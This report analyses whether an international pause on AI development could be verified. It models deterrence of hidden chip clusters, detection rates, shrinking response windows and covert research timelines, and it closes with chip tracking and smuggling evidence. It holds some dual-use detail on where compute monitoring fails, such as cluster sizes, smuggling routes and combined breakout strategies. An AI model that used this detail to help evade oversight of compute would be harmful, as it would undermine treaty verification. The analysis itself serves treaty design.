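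The example also uses much lower risks than the scenario from which Gan took the model's other inputs. In simulations based on that scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 2.3% if both pause for 36 months. With these risks, the leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race survivable enough. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a treaty would need some other response, such as sabotage or sanctions.

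In a milder scenario, where full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat to restart the race is credible from the first day, but avoiding the race is worth less. At the example's cost of monitoring, the two countries would support the agreement for only 0.1 months, or about three days. Halving that cost extends this to 5.3 months. This kind of agreement therefore works only if the race is dangerous enough to be worth preventing but not so dangerous that nobody would resume it.

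### Between the lowest rate that deters and the highest that both will pay for

With the example's payoffs, the break-even detection probability is 32%, so cheating does not pay if monitors miss it during the window no more than 68% of the time. The chance of missing it is exp(−m × w), which can therefore be at most 1.5 / 2.2. Taking logarithms gives

m × w ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383.

With a window of 12 months, monitors need a detection rate of at least 0.383 / 12 = 0.0319 per month. At this rate, they would take 31 months on average to find a cluster, more than twice the window. This rate can still deter a cheater, who has to consider the chance that monitors get lucky and find the cluster within the window.

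Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, where m is the number of findings a month. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept monitoring that reduces its payoff by more than 1.5. The highest acceptable rate is therefore 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement is possible if the lowest rate that deters hidden clusters is below this limit. It is below the limit at the start of the pause, but monitoring at that rate reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, more than half of what the country gains from the agreement.

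The two limits imply a critical window of 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. If a cheater can succeed sooner than that, both governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. A longer window makes the agreement possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing is still an equilibrium. A government that expects its rival to break out does better by breaking out as well.

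A larger payoff from a successful breakout raises the necessary detection rate. If that payoff is 10 and the others stay the same, monitors must make 0.149 findings a month, nearly three times what the countries would pay for. If the payoff is 10 because control is worth more, complying is worth about 6.3 and racing about 3.6, as noted earlier. The necessary rate then rises only to about 0.070, and the countries will pay for up to 0.103 because a joint pause protects more.

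### How growing computing capacity shortens the window

Chip production can continue during a pause on AI research. If computing capacity keeps doubling every six months while both countries' AI stops advancing, a follower that breaks out later has more chips and catches up sooner. To an outside observer, the lead would still look like six months throughout the pause, but the leader would have less and less time to defend it.

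| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Cost to each country | Payoff of complying after this cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Since a race is worth 1.0, the agreement still benefits both countries at month 18 but not at month 24. Deterrence would still be technically possible at month 24, but each country would have to spend more on it than the agreement is worth. The window reaches the critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that both countries would rather race than pay for adequate monitoring. Plan A's pause would last five years, more than three times as long as 18.9 months.

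A treaty with a fixed deadline for detection would fail without anyone noticing. Suppose it requires monitors to find violations within a year, which is soon enough for a violation that starts on the first day of the pause. If a follower breaks out at month 12 and monitors find it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found it. Gan suggests shortening the deadline over time or ending the pause earlier.

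The window shrinks because computing capacity grows, so slowing the growth of chips would help. With no growth the window would not shrink at all, whereas if capacity doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. The AI Futures Project warns of the same danger in long international pauses, which accumulate unused computing capacity that it calls "dry tinder". Its Plan A therefore includes a way to destroy chips if the agreement collapses. This would prevent a sudden race with the declared chips, but it would miss any chips that monitors had not found and leave the injured country with fewer chips for its own restart.

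The length of the takeoff, assumed to be 18 months, has little effect on how long the agreement lasts. Gan repeated the calculation with progress half as fast, so that the leader needs 36 months to get from 0 to 1, and kept the follower's lead and catch-up times the same. The agreement lasted until month 19.1 instead of 18.9.

### Cheaper monitoring, slower responses and shared safety research

The cost of monitoring and the time needed to restart change the result much more. The table shows the last month in which both countries would support the agreement.

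| Cost of monitoring | No delay in restarting | One month | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Twice as much | never | never | never |

These calculations assume a 36-month pause. From month 31.8 onward, a new breakout could no longer succeed before the leader restarts on schedule.

In the example, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Iklé thought an injured country would respond with steps ranging from appeals to world opinion to military measures. These all take time, so an argument among allies about whether the evidence is good enough could use up much of the time available to respond. A government can shorten the delay by keeping its research teams together and deciding in advance which findings would trigger a restart. These measures also look like preparations to break out of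 the treaty, which may be a reason to agree on them in the treaty itself.

Gan may understate the burden of monitoring by counting only resources, such as inspectors and equipment, and leaving out the secrets that monitoring exposes. Daley argues that the records inspectors need could also reveal how fast a country can mobilize its chips and which sites do military work. Better analysis makes this problem worse because it lets a rival learn more from the same records. A government that fears such exposure will allow less access, so technical progress could leave less room for an agreement even as it made each inspection cheaper. The objection applies most strongly to declared data centers. Using satellites or trade records to search for undeclared clusters requires no access to sensitive sites, although the watched government may still resent it.

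Making the agreement more valuable can also prolong it. Gan considers a treaty that commits both countries to the same amount of safety research during the pause. Without that commitment, the follower would learn half as fast as the leader. The agreed research makes complying safer but doesn't help a country that breaks out. In the simulations, this research cuts the risk of catastrophe for a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%.

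The payoff calculation uses a 10% risk for a joint pause, chosen separately from the simulations. Cutting this risk by 32%, to 6.8%, raises the payoff of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more valuable to both sides. The critical window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. This remains an improvement as long as checking the safety research adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

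The gain of 6.6 months is probably optimistic because it comes from applying the simulated percentage cut to a risk more than four times as high as the simulated one. The simulated risk falls by only 0.7 percentage points. Gan estimates that each point cut from the risk adds about two months to the agreement, so subtracting 0.7 points from the assumed 10% would extend it by about a month and a half.

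### Rivals of nearly equal strength

The window is long in the main example because the follower depends on copying, which slows down as it catches up. A follower with more chips can rely on its own research, which doesn't. Gan keeps the six-month lag and lets the follower do more of its own research. If copying supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, the starting window is 9.1 months and the agreement lasts until month 8.0. At 41%, the window is 7.6 months and the agreement lasts until month 2.5. A follower with as many chips as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and no agreement is possible at the assumed cost. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months, and the same two countries could at least begin a pause.

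If the countries are also equal in capability, a secret project puts its owner ahead on the first day. No amount of monitoring can prevent that, so deterrence depends heavily on whether a modest technical lead would let one country overpower the other. Gan measures the lead in months of full-speed progress from the start of the takeoff. If six months of progress are decisive, no agreement is possible at the assumed cost. If it takes nine months of progress, the agreement lasts until month 5.7. With 12 months it lasts until month 12.4, and with 18 months until month 22.8.

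A lead strengthens deterrence by giving the leader longer to react, but an unequal race may also weaken it by giving the follower less reason to comply. In the example, each country has half the control whether they race or both comply. If the leader would have 55% instead, the follower gains less from the agreement and more from breaking out, so its critical window rises to 8.94 months and the agreement ends at month 10.8. A 60% share for the leader ends the agreement at month 2.9, while a 45% share extends it to month 25.7.

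The leader can also cheat, but its window is harder to derive because it has no one to catch up with. The main example assumes a window of 12 months throughout the pause. If the window instead shrinks as computing capacity grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress by the leader would be decisive, the leader becomes the more dangerous potential cheater and the agreement ends at month 12.4.

### Deterrence without assurance

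Monitoring that only just deters gives little assurance, since a breakout at the start of the pause still succeeds 68% of the time.

Monitors need a rate of at least ln(1/β) / w to keep the chance of success below β. Gan gives this formula but does not apply it to particular values of β, so the figures below are new calculations, using the 12-month window and the example's monitoring cost.

| Chance that a breakout succeeds | Findings a month needed | Multiple of the rate that deters | Cost to each country |
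|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.032 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.058 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 0.116 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 0.192 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 1% | 0.384 | 12.0 | 10.4 |

Limiting a breakout's chance of success to 10% takes six times as much monitoring as deterrence does and would cost each country 5.2, but neither will pay more than 1.5. The most monitoring they would buy, 0.0556 findings a month, leaves a breakout with a 51% chance of success. Even on the first day of the pause, the countries would accept the 10% standard only if monitoring cost less than 30% of what the example assumes. After a year of pausing, the window is shorter and the same standard requires 0.267 findings a month.

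How much this matters depends on how sure a government is that its rival will not try. If it puts the chance of an attempt at 2%, a 68% success rate leaves a 1.4% chance of losing everything, which it may accept. If it puts the chance of an attempt at 30%, the chance of losing everything rises to about 20%. The rival might try because, for example, it values control more than anyone realized, underestimates the monitors, or has new leaders who enjoy risk. Monitoring that merely meets the break-even condition offers little protection in these cases.

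No calculation can determine the right standard. Daley regards adequate verification as a political settlement within the limits of the technical evidence, and expects opponents of a treaty to treat every possible evasion as proof that nobody can verify it. Demands for more certainty then lead to more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying and make governments restrict access again. Moving from deterrence to assurance could be especially hard because it requires several times as much monitoring when governments are already reluctant to accept more.

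Some assurance against a breakout can come from measures other than detection. With the same monitors, a country would be safer if it could restart within days or defend itself against whatever a slightly better AI might do. In the model, such measures lengthen the window or make a successful breakout less valuable. A 24-month window would halve every rate in the table.

### Assumptions behind the window

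Modest changes to the illustrative payoffs and the assumed cost of monitoring can make an agreement last for years or prevent it altogether, so the dates do not forecast how long a real treaty would last. The more reliable result is that a pause becomes harder to protect as computing capacity grows, if the payoffs and costs stay fixed. The model also assumes that every finding is true and that both sides know it, although real monitors will sometimes accuse a country that is complying.

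The model treats each review date as a separate game, so it leaves out how expectations about later dates affect earlier decisions. A government that expects the agreement to collapse at month 19 may see little point in complying at month 17, but countries that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by breaking it. The model also assumes that a cheater cannot stop its project once it has started, even to negotiate a return to the pause after being discovered.

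Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that a temporary lead is worth having. The window closes when the follower passes the leader's frozen AI, but in Gan's simulation the contest continues after that. A follower that breaks out on the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader. It then has nothing left to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. The breakout helps the follower only if it can use its lead in the meantime, for example to disarm the leader or sabotage its research.

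It is uncertain whether a short lead would last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulated two competing economies after one had led in advanced AI for 3 to 24 months. The gap closed in only about 20% of the runs, and the length of the initial lead barely affected that share. But the model draws its inputs from wide ranges that are partly guesswork, and in more than 60% of the draws a lead in AI technology is self-reinforcing. The 20% therefore mostly reflects those ranges and is weak evidence of the real odds. The simulations also cover income over 20 years, not military power.

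They do offer some support for acting early. Sytsma took the runs in which the leader ended up at least 100 times as rich as the follower and tested what happened if the follower intervened once the gap was fivefold. A strong effort to deny the leader technology and hardware prevented the hundredfold gap in only about 12% of cases when AI progress reinforced itself, compared with 93% when it did not. Late detection may therefore still be useful if AI advances gradually, but of little use if each advance speeds up the next.

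Gan's cheater also secretly resumes its normal research program with all the chips that the program would use, whereas a hidden cluster might have only a small fraction of them. In the simplified model with constant research speed, cutting the follower's chips by 99% makes its own research one-tenth as fast. If diffusion continues as before, the time to catch up rises from 12 months to about 28, and the detection rate needed for deterrence falls from 0.032 to 0.014 findings a month. Monitors could therefore deter the owner of a cluster one-hundredth the size even if they found such clusters at less than half the rate. The 28 months is probably an underestimate, since even copied algorithms take chips to test and use. Catching up also takes longer if the owner cannot add chips to the cluster during the pause, because its research capacity then stops growing with the world's supply.

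## How fast covert research could bring a decisive advantage

In Gan's example, a follower with all its chips needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing, and one with a hundredth of them needs at least 28 months. To gain a decisive advantage, a government must also get well ahead and then turn its better AI into something its rivals cannot withstand. The payoff time is the period from the start of secret research to when it gains that advantage. It depends on how many chips the project has, how good its models are at the start, how much research it can copy from outside, and how far AI can speed up its own improvement.

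### Two hundred times fewer chips

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is believable because smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The scenario's world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research. Open research therefore has about 200 times as many chips as the covert project.

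With 200 times fewer chips than the rest of the world, the project would be less than 200 times slower, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. Researchers run their most promising experiments first, and large programs duplicate some of their own work. A common model makes research speed proportional to the number of chips raised to an exponent below 1. Gan uses 0.5, the square root, so the project would take about 14 years to discover what the rest of the world could discover in one.

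The right exponent is uncertain. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the chips would make self-accelerating AI research about five times as fast. That implies a higher exponent, 0.7, which would make the covert project 41 times slower. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times the chips would only double the speed, and the covert project would be 5 times slower.

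Comparing the covert project with the whole world may also be wrong, since competing companies repeat much of each other's research. In the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the planners estimates that the project would have about 30 times fewer chips than the leading labs had before the deal, even if its government had prepared the diversion competently.

Gan's model can be used to estimate roughly how long a project with this shortage would take. In the model, the leader takes 18 months to get from automated engineering to AI better than any human scientist, and its computing capacity keeps doubling during that time. A hidden cluster probably couldn't grow like that. Without that growth, the leader would need about 32 months under the square-root rule, and a project with one-thirtieth as many chips would need 5.5 times as long, or 173 months. The last two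 columns of the table were calculated in this way for this report, and they leave out anything the project copies from others.

| Exponent | Slowdown with 200 times fewer chips | Slowdown with 30 times fewer chips | Months for the whole distance | Months if it starts halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 times | 2.8 times | 69 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 14 times | 5.5 times | 173 | 42 |
| 0.7 | 41 times | 11 times | 440 | 106 |

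Doubling the size of the cluster would cut the 173 months to about 123, a much smaller change than switching from one exponent to another. Treaty negotiators would therefore learn more from better evidence about how research speed depends on chips than from a more accurate count of missing chips.

A project that runs for 14 years also has to keep its hardware working. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thought most GPUs, the chips used for AI, break after about five years of use. If so, the project would have to replace its chips twice. The new ones would be faster, but each delivery would give monitors another chance to detect the project.

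### Starting models and copied algorithms

The last column of the table shows how much a good starting model helps. In Gan's model, AI does research ten times as fast on the same chips at the end of the distance as at the beginning. The leader takes about 15 months to get halfway and another 3 months to finish. For a cluster that never grows, the second half takes about a quarter of the total time, so a project that starts halfway needs 42 months instead of 173.

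A treaty signed late is therefore harder to protect. Members of the AI Futures Project consider covert projects much more worrying if the agreement begins after AI has automated coding, and in their scenario it begins a year before that point. Even then, a covert project could later gain access to more capable AI than it started with. Plan A would eventually let companies offer AI as capable as top human experts, which a covert project would want to use for research. According to Plan A, doing this unnoticed would be very hard because the companies would monitor customers' requests. This monitoring would not catch a covert project that stole the model and ran it on its own chips.

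Algorithms are easier to obtain. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, so a covert project could read it too. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, and the project gets the full benefit, then in about three years it could train what the leading labs could train before the deal, despite a 30-fold shortage of chips.

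But many improvements help only those who have a lot of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs and relatively small gains in little ones. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale in this way. If only a tenth of each year's improvement (on a logarithmic scale) worked on a small cluster, making up for the shortage of chips would take 31 years instead of three. Davidson suggests encouraging this dependence on scale by favoring algorithms that need large clusters and by fitting legal software so closely to legal hardware that it runs badly on anything else.

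### Whether AI research can speed itself up

These timetables include some acceleration, because better AI does research faster, but some researchers expect much more. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, published in 2025, described a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves vastly within months or years, mainly by using its chips more efficiently. This matters for hidden clusters because it would not require new chips.

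Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson as well as scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, explain what determines whether software progress would accelerate. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but good ideas also become harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. When r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, whereas below 1 each takes longer and progress fades.

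In a 2025 analysis of past AI research, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated that r was between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields. Chan and colleagues average the results and find that each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. Efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, so the following doublings would take 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

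A covert project would go through the same sequence but at a slower initial pace. If it has 30 times fewer chips and the square-root rule holds, its first doubling takes 25 months and all nine doublings take about 94 months. That is much faster than steady progress would be, but the project still finishes more than six years after a leading lab would have.

The estimates of r are also shaky. They come from a period when computing capacity was growing quickly, so they may credit software with gains that came from chips, and they measure research effort by counting authors of papers. In two of the three subfields, the 90% range extends below 1. If r were 0.73, the low end of one range, nine doublings would take even a well-equipped lab about eight years. At the other extreme, if each doubling took 76% as long as the last, the equations would predict infinite progress in under 19 months. Chan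 and colleagues acknowledge that the equations break down in the limit.

The main objection to a software-driven explosion is that a shortage of chips would limit experiments, even though AI labor would be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers once AI reaches expert level, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. A project with a hundredth of that capacity could still run 200,000. But these researchers would need chips to test their ideas, and the same chips cannot run researchers and experiments at once.

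Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labor can replace computing capacity. In their main estimate, labor is a good substitute, so a shortage of chips would not stop the acceleration. This result depends on small experiments being informative. If progress instead requires experiments at the scale of the largest models, chips may remain the bottleneck however many AI researchers there are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not settle this, because its model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments.

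How quickly a hidden cluster could advance research depends heavily on how large its experiments must be. At 40% of their peak speed, 500,000 H100s perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a day, enough to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 four times. If models of that size can teach the project what it needs, it could run well over a thousand such experiments a year. But a reader of *AI 2027* estimated that training the scenario's most advanced AI would take 4 × 10²⁸ operations, which would occupy the whole cluster for more than six years. If only experiments near that scale are useful, the project will make little progress.

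Evidence from inside AI companies supports rapid automation more than an explosion. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. They also quote OpenAI as saying that it uses AI assistance in practically all parts of the company. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Tasks that AI still fails at would slow a covert project more than a company, because the project has fewer people to do them and cannot recruit openly.

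So far, faster research has not clearly led to faster progress. IFP notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests had found no recent acceleration in AI abilities, although Anthropic's tests of its own Mythos models had found some. Progress may slow for lack of training data, or because skills learned on problems with checkable answers fail to carry over to messier ones. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

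On this evidence, a cluster with one-thirtieth as many chips as a leading lab would more plausibly take several years than several months to bring a decisive advantage. A single training run can take three months or more, so a project that succeeded in three months would have time for one at most. It would have to start with AI that was close to fully automating research and improve it mainly by methods that avoid full retraining. This is unlikely but cannot be ruled out, and it becomes more likely the later a treaty begins.

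### From better AI to a decisive advantage

How capable a covert project's AI must be to bring a decisive advantage depends on how capable everyone else's AI is. One of Plan A's planners argued that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little geopolitical advantage under Plan A. If the world had instead dismantled its chip industry, the same project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient by 2040. It could then be a few years from automating AI research and a few more from superintelligence. A strict treaty therefore gives a covert project less to copy, but also means its rivals have weaker AI to defend themselves with.

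A critic in the same discussion answered that owning the best AI is not enough. Unless the AI can build invincible weapons in a basement, its owner also needs robots, factories and drones. In a world without advanced chips or robots, other countries would see these being built and could bomb them. But under Plan A, much of the industry would already exist. A secret AI could plan the seizure of a few percent of the legal data centers, then use them to direct robots and drones built for other purposes.

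Cyberattacks require the least construction, and Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as a field where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. They add that AI can speed up cyberdefense, although this assumes the defender has comparable AI. Even a very successful cyberattack would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it also prevented retaliation.

That would probably mean finding the victim's submarines. A paper on AI and international security by researchers at OpenAI considers what would happen if by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, far more than military planners now prepare for. A government with a one-year lead in such AI would be about ten years ahead of its rivals in sensing technology, measured at the old rate. But it would still have to manufacture the sensors and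 place them across the oceans, and AI can speed up that work much less than design. Its rivals could use that time to change their patrols or build up other forces.

Deployment adds to the payoff time, except for software-only advantages. A year of research followed by two years of building weapons gives a payoff time of three years. If the other side found the cluster in the second year, it would be too late to stop the research, and the owner could have copied the results elsewhere. But the other side could still attack the factories or prepare a defense. The factories may also be easier to find than the cluster.

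### What each payoff time requires of monitors

If the other side can respond at once, the payoff time is the response window, and Gan's deterrence condition determines how quickly monitors must find a cluster on average. In the running example, the longest average detection time that still deters cheating is the payoff time divided by 0.383. If undetected cheating is worth 10 instead of 3.2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the divisor is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79. The table shows results for four payoff times, which are new calculations rather than published estimates.

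| Payoff time | Longest average time to detection (T = 3.2) | Chance of detection within a year | Longest average time to detection (T = 10) | Chance of detection within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 months | 78% | 1.7 months | 99.9% |
| 12 months | 31 months | 32% | 6.7 months | 83% |
| 36 months | 94 months | 12% | 20 months | 45% |
| 120 months | 313 months | 4% | 67 months | 16% |

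For comparison, the six weapons projects that became known under earlier treaties had stayed hidden for a little over six years on average. If monitors detected cheating at that rate, they would deter a cheater with a payoff time of 36 months and a prize of 3.2. They would narrowly fail to deter one with a payoff time of 120 months and a prize of 10.

Delays in responding matter most when the payoff time is short. If a government takes two months to react and the payoff time is three months, monitors have one month to detect a cluster in time. The average detection time would then have to be at most 2.6 months for a prize of 3.2, or 17 days for a prize of 10. The same delay makes almost no difference when the payoff time is ten years.

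A cheater will not know in advance how long its research will take to pay off, and even a small chance of very fast research can mean that monitors must find clusters much sooner. Suppose the prize is 10 and the government expects research to take 120 months, but sees a 10% chance that AI accelerates so much that three months are enough. Monitors must then find clusters within 48 months on average, instead of the 67 that would otherwise be enough. If the chance of the fast outcome is 20%, the average drops to 16 months. The requirement tightens this much because, with a prize of 10, cheating is deterred only if it would succeed no more than one time in six. If the chance of the fast outcome is higher than that, monitors can deter cheating only by catching some of the fast projects too. Forecasts of average research speed are therefore a poor guide to how much monitoring a treaty needs when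 the prize is large.

The AI Futures Project estimates the combined effect of slow progress and detection. Its best guess is that a covert project has about a 10% chance of reaching AI that surpasses top human experts before 2040 without being detected. It puts the chance that the deal itself dissolves or seriously weakens by then at about 50%. The AI Futures Project concludes that a 10% chance of success is too low to make a covert project worth attempting. In the running example, however, if every failed project leaves its government with 1.0, a 10% chance of success makes cheating worthwhile once the prize exceeds 16. A government that expected AI to let it disarm its rivals could well value success that highly.

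### Davidson's objection to stockpiled chips

Davidson's objection to Plan A concerns declared chips, rather than the limited number of hidden chips discussed so far. The plan holds back software while chip production continues, so the world's computing capacity grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Using the estimate that ten times as many chips make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, Davidson calculates that it would happen 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

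Unused software would accumulate too. Companies would publish new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A government that broke the agreement could apply all the forbidden ones at once. In Gan's model, the response window is still about six months after two years of growing chip stocks. In Davidson's version, monitoring over months would be too slow to matter. With a prize of 10, monitors would have to detect a breakout within eight days on average if the payoff time were two weeks, and within about 13 hours if it were one day.

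These speeds depend heavily on the exponent. Under the square-root rule, the increases would be 10-fold and 100-fold, and a year of progress would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raised the more basic difficulty that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, adding chips will not shorten it. If a tenth of a year's research consisted of such waiting, making the rest 25 times faster would reduce the year to seven weeks, and making it 600 times faster would reduce it to just over five. Researchers might find ways around many of these delays, but finding and testing them would also take time. Another commenter thought the slow step would be training, because today's AI cannot acquire deep new skills without it, however quickly it generates ideas.

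The planners anticipated this problem and designed the agreement so that a government that broke out would lose its chips. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded permission from the other side. If either government broke the agreement, the other could cut off permission and destroy the violator's data centers.

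Davidson doubts that this would work. The injured government would have to detect the violation and destroy the violator's data centers within days, while the violator tried to sabotage the monitoring and copied its models elsewhere. Davidson worries more that the injured government might decide not to act. Destroying the violator's data centers would invite retaliation against its own, and to prevent a quick recovery both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of their economies. The exchange would also leave China further behind. Davidson calculates that its computing capacity would fall from about half that of the United States to about a tenth, because each country would keep a reserve of older chips that matched its share before the deal.

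Davidson suggests instead limiting chip production first and letting software advance slowly. This would avoid the stockpile, and governments could still add chips later if software turned out to be the more dangerous route, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. The planners prefer the opposite order partly because of hidden clusters. Software advances would shorten a covert project's payoff time because it can copy published algorithms, whereas more chips in legal data centers would not. Davidson accepts this as a serious drawback and remains unsure which approach is safer.

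A violator could also combine both routes. It could spend years developing forbidden software on a small hidden cluster, where slow progress attracts little attention, then seize its declared data centers and run the software there. This final stage might take only weeks. Monitors at the declared sites would see the seizure immediately, but the other side would have only those weeks to shut the sites down, instead of the years it would have if it found the hidden cluster beforehand.

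## What monitors can find, by size of cluster

Whether monitors can meet such deadlines depends heavily on the cluster's size. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about as much power as 80,000 households, while a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tried to establish how small a cluster can get before detection fails. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. Six of the eight proposals for AI agreements they reviewed include satellite surveillance, but none examines how well it would work on smaller clusters.

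Some of the proposed limits are low enough for this to matter. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 chips, and two of the eight proposals limit computing speed. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require licenses for clusters above roughly 100 H100s and ban those above 10,000. Anthony Aguirre's proposal would require licenses above roughly 1,000 H100s and ban clusters above 100,000.

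### Counting chips at the factory and after the sale

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for now because such plants are so large and complex. Tracking would work almost as well against small clusters as against large ones, although a few chips are easier to steal in transit than many. If tracking succeeded, a cheater would have to rely on chips made before the treaty.

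But China also makes AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China. American monitors could count Huawei's chips directly only if China let inspectors into the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how the two countries would check each other.

Epoch AI's records are the best public accounting of chips that companies have already sold. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, they identify the corporate owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to unnamed Chinese customers and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. These numbers appear to be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of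 the world total.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides estimated sales among companies using financial disclosures, analysts' reports and news stories. It does not trace individual chips. Its estimate for Google's own chips ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and the difference of 1.4 million would fill 140 clusters of 10,000 each. The records also show who owns the chips but not where they are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the 20.2 million, though it looked only for large sites.

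A newer Epoch AI project tracks which countries AI chips go to. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, and that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the percentage error in this accounting stays the same, the number of chips it could miss will grow quickly too.

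Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. A cluster could be larger, though, if it also contained chips that the records wrongly assign to a known company.

### What smuggling reveals about the records

Chip smugglers try to stay out of these records, so their success gives some idea of how well the records expose deliberate hiding. Indictments and news investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted toward China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate of the actual total is 660,000, which is about a third of China's computing capacity.

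This estimate depends on the share of smuggling that has been discovered, which no one has measured. Epoch AI assumes it is probably about 25% but could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, based partly on studies of tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It chose a higher share than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. This is only partly reassuring for a treaty, because the chips may have been running for years by the time the offender is caught.

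The largest known cases also suggest that volume alone does not make smuggling easy to stop. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Journalists found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The whereabouts of the other 50,000 or so are unclear, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China.

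Customs data can expose a trade that no single company's records would show. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues use. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined trade data with company registers and Chinese government records, and identified university purchases as one of three routes into China.

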